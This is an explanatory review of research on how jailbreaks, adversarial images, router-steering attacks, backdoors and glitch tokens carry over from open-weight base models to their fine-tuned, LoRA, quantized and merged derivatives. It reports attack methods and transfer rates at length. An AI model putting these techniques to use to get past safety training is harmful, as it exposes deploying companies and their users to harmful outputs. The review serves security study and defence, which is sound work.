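# Vulnerabilities shared by models derived from one open-weight base model

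## What do models built on one open-weight base have in common?

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known examples. Training a model from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one, so most people who need a specialised model start from somebody else's. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a position paper on who should have access to capable AI, lists what people do with published weights: they fine-tune them for a new purpose, combine them with other models, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, embed them in software agents, and upload the result for others to modify again.

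A base model is the model at the start of a chain of derived models. A derivative is any model made by modifying a base model's weights, and a lineage is a base model together with all its direct and indirect derivatives. The faults that members of a lineage can share depend on what they have in common.

### Weights, training and tokens

Weights are the numbers a model uses to predict what comes next in a text. Nearly all of them are in large matrices, which the model applies layer by layer. Models are usually labeled by their number of weights, so an 8B model has about eight billion.

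Developers set a model's weights in two stages. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first, pretraining, as training at massive scale on a simple task such as predicting the next word. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Meta also built in its safety mitigations at this stage, so the model learned to refuse harmful requests after it had acquired most of its knowledge.

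Meta published Llama 3.1 in three sizes, each available as a raw pretrained model and as an "Instruct" model with post-training. Other developers can use either version as the base for a derivative. Research papers don't always distinguish between the two. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) study jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests its training taught it to refuse. They call their starting models "pretrained", but these are released chat models that already had safety training, whereas a raw model would have no trained refusals to bypass.

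A separate component, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and passes each token's number to the model. The model uses that number to look up a vector in its embedding table, a matrix with one row per token, and the first layer takes this vector as input. After the last layer, an output matrix, also with one row per token, turns the final internal vector into a score for every possible next token.

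These tables can be a large part of a small model. The Qwen3 models, which Alibaba's Qwen Team describe in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The smallest has 0.6 billion weights. Each row of its table holds 1,024 numbers, so the table has about 156 million, or about a quarter of the model's weights. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) notes that this model uses one matrix for both input and output, while the 14B model uses two of the same shape.

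Each row of the embedding table corresponds to a token by its position in the vocabulary, so anyone who replaces the tokenizer has to retrain the table. People who adapt a model seldom do this. Developers also tend to keep the vocabulary during their own post-training. According to *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B share a vocabulary, as do those of Qwen2.5 7B.

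### Ways of making a derivative

As long as the architecture stays the same, one can write the weights of any derivative as

W = W₀ + ΔW

where W₀ stands for the base's weights and ΔW for the change. By itself the equation is trivial, since any two models of the same shape differ by something. It becomes informative when ΔW is small, or when it leaves some of the matrices alone, and this is where the methods differ.

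**Full fine-tuning** continues training from W₀, usually on a small dataset for one purpose, and can change every weight. ΔW then contains as many numbers as the base, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *LoRA*. Only the architecture and, in ordinary practice, the tokenizer are sure to stay exactly the same. The rest stays close to the base because training starts from the base's values and does not run for long. Tan and colleagues rely on this when they treat a base as a stand-in for its fine-tunes. They argue that, in practice, fine-tuning preserves much of a model's representations, the vectors of internal activations that it computes for an input. This is an observation about typical fine-tuning and may not hold for a long or aggressive run.

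**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation), proposed by Hu and colleagues, trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes the base weight matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, and represents the change to it as a product BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 32. B starts at zero, so the derivative begins as an exact copy of the base. After training, its maker can add BA to W₀ and store the sum as an ordinary model, or keep A and B in a separate file, called an adapter, which works only alongside the base.

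The method trains r(d + k) numbers per matrix in place of d × k. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Turbo Connection* (2026) works the total out from the layer sizes. Each of the model's 32 layers has two attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, two of 4,096 by 1,024, and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 14,336. Adapting all seven takes

2r(4,096 + 4,096) + 2r(4,096 + 1,024) + 3r(4,096 + 14,336) = 81,920r

numbers per layer. At rank 16 that comes to 1.31 million per layer and 41.94 million in all, which is also the count that Singh, Brunello and colleagues (2025), in *L1RA*, report from an actual training run. It is about 0.5 per cent of eight billion. Other settings give other shares. On the 9B version of Google's Gemma 2, ranks from 4 to 32 on the attention matrices alone came to between 0.048 and 0.387 per cent of the weights in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026). At the low end, *Gated Integration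 of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) counts 2.10 million for Llama 2 7B, with rank 4 and only two matrices per layer, or 0.03 per cent. *Turbo Connection* has a rank-140 setting with 367 million, nearly 5 per cent.

The seven matrices in the sum do not include the embedding table or the output matrix, so in a derivative of this common type, every row of both is the same as in the base. Users can also apply LoRA to these two, but none of the counts above includes them.

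Models with separate adapters can share a single stored copy of the base. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would need about 354 gigabytes of storage, with 350 gigabytes for the base and 35 megabytes for each adapter. A hundred full fine-tunes would need about 35 terabytes.

A small adapter can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and others used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computation. A derivative made with a small adapter may therefore act differently from its base, but the adapter's small size is some reason to expect that behaviour unrelated to the fine-tuning data stayed roughly the same.

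**Continued pretraining** trains the model further on its original next-token objective, using far more text than fine-tuning normally involves. Meta did this while developing Llama 3 to extend its context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and Alibaba ended Qwen3's pretraining with hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. Other developers use the same technique to add a language or a specialist field. This much training can change all the weights substantially. The vocabulary usually stays the same, though a developer may add new tokens.

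**Quantization** stores each weight at lower numerical precision without any new learning, so ΔW is the rounding error. *Witness Overlap* (2026) offers a check on how much of the base's pattern remains. Its method compares the weights of related models to decide which of two is the parent, using other members of the lineage as reference points. With weights rounded to 8 bits, the method still identified the base in all three lineages tested and the parent in all 37 parent-child links. With a single reference model, it was right in 97 or 93 per cent of comparisons, depending on the similarity measure.

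Coarser rounding adds more error. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) repeatedly converted a 7B coding model from 4-bit to 16-bit form and back while merging adapters into it, and puts the added error at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent per cycle. That figure is for a model already in 4-bit form, and the first rounding, to sixteen possible levels per weight, adds more error. Neither paper tested vulnerabilities, so these figures for the weights don't show whether rounding disrupts a particular attack.

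Developers can combine these methods freely. *Pramana* (2026) fine-tuned a model for a school of classical Indian logic and published it as a small adapter, a merged standalone model and quantized files for home computers.

**Merging** gives a derivative more than one parent. According to *modelDNA* (2026), all the mainstream methods that blend weights amount to a nearly linear combination of the parents, matrix by matrix. Take two fine-tunes of one base and average them with shares a and 1 − a:

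a(W₀ + ΔW₁) + (1 − a)(W₀ + ΔW₂) = W₀ + aΔW₁ + (1 − a)ΔW₂

Merging two fine-tunes of the same base model dilutes the changes each one made but keeps the base weights, W₀, in full. Merging is therefore a poor way to remove a weakness that was already in W₀.

### Lineage, family and distillation

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name. The Qwen3 family has six ordinary models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and two that use only some of their weights for each token. All eight share a tokenizer and a pretraining dataset of 36 trillion tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes no step that derives one size's pretrained weights from another's, so the 8B and 14B models count as separate bases, each with its own line of derived models. A tokenizer fault could appear in every size, and several sizes might separately learn a backdoor planted in the shared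 training data. But a fault that arose in the 8B model's weights is not by itself a reason to expect the same fault in the 14B model.

Terms for a base model and its descendants vary. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, calls them a "family", as does *Witness Overlap*.

In some families, the smaller models are derived from larger ones. The French developer Mistral AI made the three sizes of *Ministral 3* (2026), at 14, 8 and 3 billion weights, by cutting down its 24B model, Mistral Small 3.1. Its engineers removed whole layers, shrank the remaining matrices and trained the result further. They then cut down the 14B model to start the 8B, and the 8B to start the 3B. The equation above no longer applies entry by entry, because the matrices have different shapes, and the further training was extensive, at between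 one and three trillion tokens. It is harder to predict how much of a weakness would survive this process than a LoRA fine-tune. All three sizes do contain an unchanged copy of the parent's image encoder, which Mistral kept frozen.

Ministral 3 also shows that a model can inherit its weights from one model and some of its behaviour from another through distillation. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, typically the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The Ministral models' weights descend from Mistral Small 3.1, which was also their teacher during pretraining. For the first stage of instruction tuning, Mistral switched to another teacher, Mistral Medium 3. On the definition used here, the resulting Instruct versions are still derivatives of Mistral Small 3.1 only. The smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones in post-training,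 so they are linked to those models through behaviour but did not inherit their weights.

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and leaves the parent unchanged, so a parent's vulnerability spreads to its child but not the reverse, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. Their experiments show something similar for harmless traits. A model gives higher probability to the examples it was trained on, and its children keep part of that increase through their own fine-tuning. Using this trace, without looking at any weights, their method identified the right parent for 74 per cent of the models in 25 small trees, compared with about 17 per cent at best for guessing. They built the trees themselves with one fixed training recipe and knew which tasks to probe, so the rate would probably be lower outside the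 experiment, where records of parentage are incomplete.

### Three kinds of inherited weakness

The first shared vulnerability is to adversarial prompts. If a bank fine-tunes a public chat model on its own correspondence and keeps the result private, an attacker can still download the public model, use a program to find text that defeats its refusals, and paste that text into the bank's chat window. Tan and colleagues tested several base models with five fine-tunes each and found that such prompts worked better on a fine-tune when they came from its own base than when they came from an unrelated model.

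A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might add doctored documents to the training data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The model behaves normally on all other requests, so a company that builds on it is unlikely to notice the backdoor. The company's own training examples lack the phrase, so they do not directly train the model to stop responding to it.

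Glitch tokens are tokens that make a model behave erratically. A vocabulary may include a string, such as a web forum username, that rarely appears in the pretraining text. The model never learned what to do with the token's row in its embedding table, and it may answer with an unrelated word when a user asks it to repeat the string.

The effect of ΔW on each of these faults depends on which part of the model the fault relies on. A glitch token depends mostly on the vocabulary and the embedding table, which LoRA usually doesn't change. A backdoor is a learned association somewhere in the layers, and later training may accidentally overwrite it. An adversarial prompt exploits the whole network's response to one exact string, so even a small change to the weights might stop it from working. These differences alone suggest that derived models inherit glitch tokens most reliably and adversarial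 prompts least.

Flaws in model files and serving software are a separate problem. Files in some formats can run code when a program opens them, and the server that answers users' requests can have bugs. These flaws can affect models from unrelated bases that use the same format or software, and updating the software fixes them for all of those models. The update doesn't remove a backdoor in a model's weights, and neither does converting the model to a safer file format, because the conversion copies those weights.

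## Do adversarial prompts found on a base model work on its fine-tunes?

Adversarial prompts found on a base model often work on its fine-tunes, but how often depends on how the attacker searches for them. The main evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who made five fine-tunes of each of eight released chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, then tested prompts found on each chat model against its fine-tunes. In their scenario, the attacker has downloaded the base and knows that the target descends from it, but has never seen the target's weights or training data and can't send it trial messages while preparing the attack. It is realistic to assume that attackers know the base, because some companies announce which open model they built on, and Tan and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred a model's base from its answers with over 90 per cent accuracy.

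### Counting a transfer

Each base has five fine-tunes, each trained on a different dataset. The datasets cover general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), programming (CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and each has between 8,000 and 80,000 examples. Training made one pass through the dataset and updated all the model's weights. Afterwards the fine-tunes still refused nearly all harmful requests made without an attack, as their bases did. This check matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and a model that no longer refuses will comply with an adversarial prompt from any source.

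For each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, the researchers searched on the base for a prompt that would make it comply. They then sent the same prompt to the fine-tunes. Their measure is the transfer success rate:

TSR = (1/N) Σᵢ J(f_base(xᵢ)) × J(f_ft(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of prompts, xᵢ is one prompt, and f_base(xᵢ) and f_ft(xᵢ) are the base model's and the fine-tune's responses to it. J is the output of a judge, another language model that returns 1 if a response carries out the harmful request and 0 if it doesn't. A prompt therefore counts only if it works on both models.

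N includes the prompts that failed on the base, so the TSR can't exceed the success rate on the base. Suppose 45 of 100 prompts work on the base and 24 of those also work on a fine-tune. The TSR is 24 per cent, but 53 per cent of the working prompts carried over. This second percentage is a better measure of inheritance because it leaves out the prompts that never worked on the base. Tan and colleagues don't report it, but dividing the TSR by the success rate on the base gives an estimate.

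### A standard search and a guided one

The standard search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to choose a string of tokens that makes the model likely to start its answer by agreeing. Tan and colleagues compared it with their own search, Probe-Guided Projection, which uses the base model's internal representations to steer towards prompts that resemble ones already known to transfer. The table gives their results on AdvBench as percentages, and the figures for fine-tunes are averages over all five.

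| Base (chat version) | GCG: works on base | GCG: works on base and fine-tune | GCG run on the fine-tune itself | Guided: works on base | Guided: works on base and fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 87 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 82 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 96 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 100 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 92 | 71.0 |
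| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 100 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 72 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 99 | 85.6 |

Prompts that GCG found on the base had a TSR of 9 to 40 per cent. Between 36 and 56 per cent of the prompts that had worked on a base carried over to its fine-tunes, and on five of the eight bases at least 60 per cent stopped working. That is a large loss for fine-tuning that made a single pass over a small dataset, and it is consistent with the expectation that an attack tied to one exact string is fragile.

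However, fine-tuning did not make the models any harder to attack. When the researchers ran GCG on the fine-tunes, it succeeded on 30 to 70 per cent of requests, within six percentage points of its success on the corresponding base. Fine-tuning only changed which strings worked. A company that keeps its weights private gets some protection, since an attacker can't rerun the search on them, but its model is no more robust than the public one.

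The guided search removes most of that advantage. Its TSR was 63 to 89 per cent and its carry-over share was 67 to 89 per cent. On every base model, its prompts did better on fine-tunes not used in the search than GCG did with full access to those fine-tunes. However, AutoDAN, a stronger direct attack that evolves readable prompts by repeated mutation, beat the guided search on four of the eight base models when the researchers ran it directly on the fine-tunes.

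For each target, the guided search learned from the other four fine-tunes of the same base. A real attacker would have to make or download such siblings, though one may be enough. Against the Alpaca fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, the TSR was 59 per cent with one sibling, 65 with two, 67 with three and 69 with all four. The siblings didn't need to share the target's subject. Against a programming fine-tune, the TSR was 72 per cent with three siblings that included a programming model and 76 with three that didn't.

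They did share the target's training recipe, which fine-tunes from another company might not. Tan and colleagues partly tested whether the recipe matters by varying how they trained the Alpaca fine-tune of Llama 2 7B. The TSR stayed largely stable when they changed the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, and it rose from 69 to 73 per cent when they used a different prompt template.

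The researchers also tested how well eleven other published methods transferred from base models to their fine-tunes, and found average success rates from 0 to 79 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how resistant the base models are. AutoDAN, for example, reached 79 per cent on the DeepSeek fine-tunes but 3 per cent on those of Llama 2 13B, and it had worked on only 5 per cent of requests on Llama 2 13B itself. Attacks that don't use any model's weights, such as role-play scripts and translation into other languages, reached between 0 and 25 per cent.

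On the fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, letting the attacker also query the target raised the guided search's success rate only modestly, from 66–78 per cent to 75–85 per cent. Two established methods that rely on such queries alone succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. They had done no better on the base model, so their low success rates reflect Llama 2's resistance to those methods more than any effect of fine-tuning.

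Two people read 50 of the responses that counted as successful attacks on the Alpaca fine-tune of Llama 2 7B. They judged 37 to be specific and usable and 13 to be vague or incomplete, and found no gibberish. If the same proportion holds for all of that model's successes, counting only the specific and usable ones would lower its attack success rate from 69 to about 51 per cent. The choice of requests seems to matter less than how strictly success is defined. The guided search had average success rates of 54 to 88 per cent on a second test set and 69 to 93 per cent on a third, while GCG again stayed at or below about 40 per cent on both.

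### LoRA, reinforcement learning and quantization

All the fine-tunes discussed so far were made by full fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues repeated the guided attack on derivatives made in other ways, using the Alpaca data for all of them. For the full fine-tunes, the TSR averaged 75 per cent across the eight bases.

With LoRA the average was 77 per cent, and the individual rates ranged from 66 to 85. The adapters had rank 8, covered two attention matrices per layer, and had about 0.06 per cent as many parameters as Llama 2 7B. The average differed by only two points from that for full fine-tuning, which could change all the weights. This suggests that full fine-tuning of this mild kind hardly disturbs whatever the guided search exploits.

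Reinforcement learning from human feedback had a clearer effect. The researchers trained the Alpaca fine-tunes further to score well with a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. The TSR fell on all eight bases, by 5 to 13 points, to an average of 67 per cent. This training didn't target jailbreaks, and it included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A developer who let the model move further, or who rewarded refusals of adversarial prompts, might see a larger drop.

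Quantization seems to make almost no difference to how well this kind of prompt works. The rates averaged 76 per cent with weights rounded to 8 bits and about 74 per cent at 4 bits. For individual base models, the rate changed by up to six points in either direction, but most of these changes could be chance, because with 100 requests per model a rate near 75 per cent has a standard error of about four points.

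Model size mattered more, at least within the Llama models. Fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B had rates of 68 to 81 per cent, depending on the dataset, compared with 52 to 58 per cent for those of Llama 3 70B and 56 to 64 per cent for those of Llama 2 70B. The researchers had the resources only for LoRA on the 70B models, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results. Fine-tunes of three smaller models, with 1.1 to 3 billion weights, had rates of 58 to 85 per cent.

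An attacker may not need the base model. Tan and colleagues ran the guided search on each of the five Llama 2 7B fine-tunes and tried the resulting prompts on the others. They describe the success rates as moderate but consistent across all targets. Someone who can download one company's fine-tune could therefore use it to find prompts that work on another company's private model, if both were fine-tuned from the same base.

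### Prompts from the wrong base

A prompt that transfers from a base model to its fine-tune might work on almost any chat model, so a high transfer rate doesn't prove inheritance. To check, Tan and colleagues ran the guided search on each base and tested the resulting prompts on Alpaca fine-tunes of the other seven. Many of these mismatched pairs had transfer rates above 60 per cent. The rates were 62 to 83 per cent when the fine-tune came from the same base, so for some pairs shared ancestry can have added only a little.

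How well the prompts transferred depended heavily on the base model they were found on. Prompts from Llama 2 13B averaged about 37 per cent on fine-tunes of other bases, while those from Llama 3 8B and the two Qwen models did much better. Prompts from Qwen 7B worked better on the DeepSeek fine-tune than on Qwen's own. The matched base was still the best source in most cases. But much of what the guided search exploits seems to be common to chat models of that generation, so it would remain a problem even if every company trained its own model from scratch.

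Ancestry matters much more for GCG. One version of the attack searched for prompts using both Llama 2 7B's chat version and Vicuna 7B, a chat model that other developers derived from Llama 2 7B. The resulting prompts succeeded on 40 per cent of requests to fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, but on 0.6 per cent of requests to fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained separately. The 13B model's greater resistance explains only part of this gap, because GCG still succeeded on about 30 per cent of requests when the researchers ran it directly on the 13B fine-tunes. The same prompts succeeded on between 1 and 22 per cent of requests to fine-tunes of the other six base models.

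How much of a base model's vulnerability a fine-tune inherits depends on the attack. GCG prompts are specific to one set of weights. They are much less effective on fine-tunes of that model, and they lose most of their remaining effectiveness on models from a different base. Guided prompts still work well on fine-tunes, but they also work on models from a different base.

The eight base models in these measurements already had safety training, so the results apply to companies that adapt a finished chat model. A company that starts from raw pretrained weights has to teach the model to refuse, and prompts that defeat Meta's safety training might fail against another company's. The base models are also old, and the newest, Qwen2.5 7B, dates from 2024. The researchers made the fine-tunes themselves with light training on public datasets, whereas a commercial developer may train for longer, use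 private data, and add filters.

### Images as attacks

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in models that accept images as well as text, using the 2B and 7B versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small component called a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The attacker uses an adversarial image instead of an adversarial prompt, adjusting its pixels until the base model complies with the harmful requests that accompany it.

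The researchers fine-tuned each base model on 3,927 examples that teach a model to reason about whether a request is safe. They did this in four ways to see which part of the model an attack depends on: training the language model alone, the language model with the projector, the language model with the vision encoder, or the whole model.

Ordinary adversarial images made on the base model succeeded on 24 to 71 per cent of requests to fine-tunes whose vision encoder had stayed frozen. They succeeded on none if fine-tuning had changed the encoder, for both model sizes and however much the attacker had altered the pixels. The encoder processes the image first, and once it has changed, an image tuned to the original encoder apparently no longer passes anything useful for the attack to the rest of the model.

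Wang and colleagues then simulated fine-tuning during the search by adding random noise to the base's encoder at every step, so that the image had to work on many slightly different copies. They also added a line of text meant to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. Success on the fine-tunes rose to between 87 and 99 per cent. When every component had been fine-tuned, it was 96 per cent for the 2B model and 87 per cent for the 7B model. On that 7B model, success fell to 18 per cent without the added text and to 2 per cent without the noise.

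These percentages call for some caution because the scoring relied only on keywords. A response counted as a success if it opened with the agreeing phrase and contained no standard refusal words, whether or not the rest was harmful. The added text instructs the model to open with that phrase, but that text alone succeeded on less than 9 per cent of requests to the safety-trained models, so it doesn't explain the result.

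A separate test avoids the problem. The researchers gave the fully fine-tuned 7B model 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, along with the adversarial image but not the added text. One automatic classifier flagged 15 per cent of the continuations as toxic without the image and 58 per cent with it. With a second classifier, the share rose from 5 to 49 per cent. Ordinary adversarial images lowered both figures.

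Wang and colleagues also show that weakened refusals are easy to mistake for an inherited flaw. They fine-tuned the 7B model's language part on 205,000 general question-and-answer pairs about images. Without any attack, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 0.4 to 45 per cent. Ordinary adversarial images made on the base model raised this share to between 76 and 91 per cent, but the model began its answer with the intended words on only 4 to 35 per cent of requests. The researchers attribute most of the non-refusals to the general loss of safety. That loss can't explain all of them, since the images roughly doubled the share, though some of the extra answers may have been irrelevant rather than harmful.

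Simulated fine-tuning helped only slightly with text when Tan and colleagues tested it as one of their eleven comparison methods. Their version added noise to the last layer of the language model and reached 13 to 40 per cent, slightly above GCG on seven of the eight base models. The large gain on images may therefore depend on the vision encoder, or on being able to adjust pixels by small amounts, which isn't possible with tokens. Adding noise to every layer might also work better.

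Adversarial images made using Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family, and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their attack, but it also suggests that the images exploit something particular to descendants of one model.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. In *MISROUTER*, Fei, He and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that searches for text that steers the router away from experts associated with refusing and towards those associated with complying. They searched for such text on six open models and tried the resulting prompts on one derivative of each.

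Several of these derivatives appear to be models that others had already published, not fine-tunes made for the experiment. They include an Italian-language version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Mixtral 8x7B trained on human preferences. This makes the test more representative of the derivatives people use, although none of the three studies attacked a commercial product known to run on a derivative.

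Fei and colleagues also tried prompts from the same six models on commercial services from the same developers, such as GPT-4o mini for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Large for Mixtral. Their results on AdvBench, in per cent, allow a comparison between a model's derivative and its developer's other products:

| Open model searched | GCG: on that model | GCG: on its derivative | GCG: on the service | Misrouter: on that model | Misrouter: on its derivative | Misrouter: on the service |
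|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 44 | 32 | 0 | 52 | 48 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18 | 18 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 10 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 76 | 74 | 0 | 96 | 88 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 48 | 46 | 0 | 62 | 58 | 2 |

Both attacks kept most of their effectiveness on the derivatives, but on the services GCG failed completely and Misrouter almost completely. The services differ from the open models in size and sometimes in architecture, and they may filter inputs and outputs, so the lack of shared weights may not fully explain the failures. Still, the result agrees with the one for the two Llama 2 sizes. Both suggest that shared starting weights help an attacker much more than a shared developer, which helps little.

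The GCG figures here are not directly comparable with those of Tan and colleagues, who found that around half or more of the working prompts failed after fine-tuning. Fei and colleagues counted every success on the derivative, including prompts that had failed on the base, so weakened refusals can raise the score. The derivative of Qwen1.5-MoE complied with 32 per cent of harmful requests with no attack. The two studies also used different judges, and the rates here move in steps of two points, which implies only about 50 requests. It is too early to conclude from GCG's apparently much better survival here that mixture-of-experts models pass on more of their weaknesses.

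The highest scores came from combining Misrouter with a known wording trick that needs no access to any model. The combination succeeded on 14 to 100 per cent of requests, depending on the derivative. On three of the six derivatives, the trick alone succeeded on at least 88 per cent, so the combined scores for those three are weak evidence of vulnerabilities inherited from the base model.

The result for GPT-OSS-20B is odder, because the combination worked on 10 per cent of requests to the base but 30 per cent of requests to the Italian derivative. So at least two-thirds of the successes on the derivative came from prompts that had failed on the base, and the TSR could not have been above 10 per cent. The more likely explanation is that the Italian training weakened the model's refusals.

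GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, both from mid-2025, are the newest bases in the three studies and had the lowest rates. Misrouter alone reached 10 per cent on the derivative of GPT-OSS-20B and 2 per cent on that of Qwen3-30B. The Qwen pair is also a weaker test of descent, because both models are Alibaba's own releases and the derivative, a coding model, may share an ancestor with the listed base rather than descend from it. But the rates were low mainly because both bases resisted the attack themselves, which left few working prompts to pass on. GCG looked similarly weak on Llama 2 13B until Tan and colleagues tried a better search on that model. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues ran their stronger methods on a base released after 2024.

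## Why do these prompts transfer, and when do they fail?

The main explanation for transfer is that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's representations in place. An adversarial prompt works by producing activations that lead the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. If fine-tuning has barely changed those activations and the layers that use them, the same prompt should have the same effect on the derived model.

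This explanation also allows for failures. A prompt that barely gets past the base model's refusals may stop working after a small shift in the activations, while one that gets past them by a wide margin can still work after a larger one. Transfer should depend on how similar the two models are and how strong the prompt is. Evidence supports both, though much of it is correlational.

### Predicting transfer from the base alone

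Tan and colleagues tested whether a base model's activations could be used to predict which prompts will transfer. They searched for jailbreak prompts on the chat version of Llama 2 7B and recorded that model's activations on each prompt at every layer. They also ran the prompts on fine-tunes and labelled each prompt by whether it worked on both the base and the fine-tune. For each layer, they then trained a linear classifier to predict the label by comparing a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. They tested the classifiers on a fine-tune whose labels they had left out of training.

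Accuracy rose with depth until about the fifteenth layer, roughly halfway through the network, then levelled off at around 75 per cent or higher. This held even when the unseen fine-tune was the mathematics model and none of the others had been trained on mathematics. Other base models showed a similar pattern.

How much the 75 per cent accuracy shows depends on what share of the prompts transferred. In the main GCG experiment on the same model, about 24 per cent of prompts worked on both the base and the fine-tune. With that share, a classifier that always predicted failure would be right about 76 per cent of the time. Among prompts that worked on the base, about 54 per cent also worked on the fine-tune, and with that share 75 per cent accuracy would be well above guessing. The accuracy is weak evidence by itself, but its rise with depth suggests that the deeper activations contain useful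 information.

A better test is whether the classifiers help an attacker. The guided search alters a prompt so that the base's activations move in the direction the classifiers associate with transfer. To check that its success didn't come from a better search procedure, Tan and colleagues combined the same guidance with a gradient search like GCG's. On the five fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, 52 to 65 per cent of transfers succeeded, compared with 21 to 27 per cent for ordinary GCG. So the directions are useful to an attacker, though the guidance also pushed prompts towards succeeding on the base itself, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

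Tan and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why such directions exist. Earlier work they cite found that safety training is concentrated in a small part of the space of possible activations, and that harmless fine-tuning mostly preserves this arrangement. Prompts that move the base model's activations out of that region would then do the same in its fine-tunes.

### Similar models fail on similar prompts

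Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, examined the same idea across a wider range of models. They used 20 released chat models from Meta's Llama 3 series, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They made 10,329 prompts by rewriting each of 313 harmful requests with each of 33 known jailbreak strategies, such as role play, encodings and appeals to authority.

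Every model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). The mean of the ten scores is the prompt's strength on that model, and the highest is its success. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores included both 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues' transfer success rate is based on one response from each model, so some prompts counted as failures might have worked on another try.

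To measure how alike two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both of them 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. The vectors of two models can't be compared directly, because they may differ in length and their coordinates don't correspond. So the researchers looked within each model for the 100 instructions whose vectors were closest to that of a given instruction. Linking every instruction to its 100 nearest neighbours produces a graph, and the similarity of models f and f′ is the share of links that their graphs have in common:

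m(f, f′) = |G_f ∩ G_f′| / |G_f ∪ G_f′|

The similarity is the number of links found in both graphs divided by the number found in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours on average, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. By chance they would share about one. Values above 0.5, which require at least 67 shared neighbours, were rare.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, the researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. Their statistic is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that failed there. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The value can be high even if few prompts succeed on the second model, as long as those that do were among the strongest on the first.

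No highly similar pair of models had weak transfer by this measure, but strong prompts also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights, though there are only six of those, and three are Meta's 70B models.

All of this evidence is correlational. Models with similar representations often come from the same developer and may share pretraining text and safety training, any of which could make them fail on the same prompts. Measuring similarity on harmless instructions keeps refusals out of the measure, but it doesn't rule out these common causes.

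In the second half of the study, Angell and colleagues made one model more like another by distillation, training a student on a teacher's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. They did this for three pairs of models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B. To preserve the student's own refusals, they mixed in 5,120 refusals that it had written before the training.

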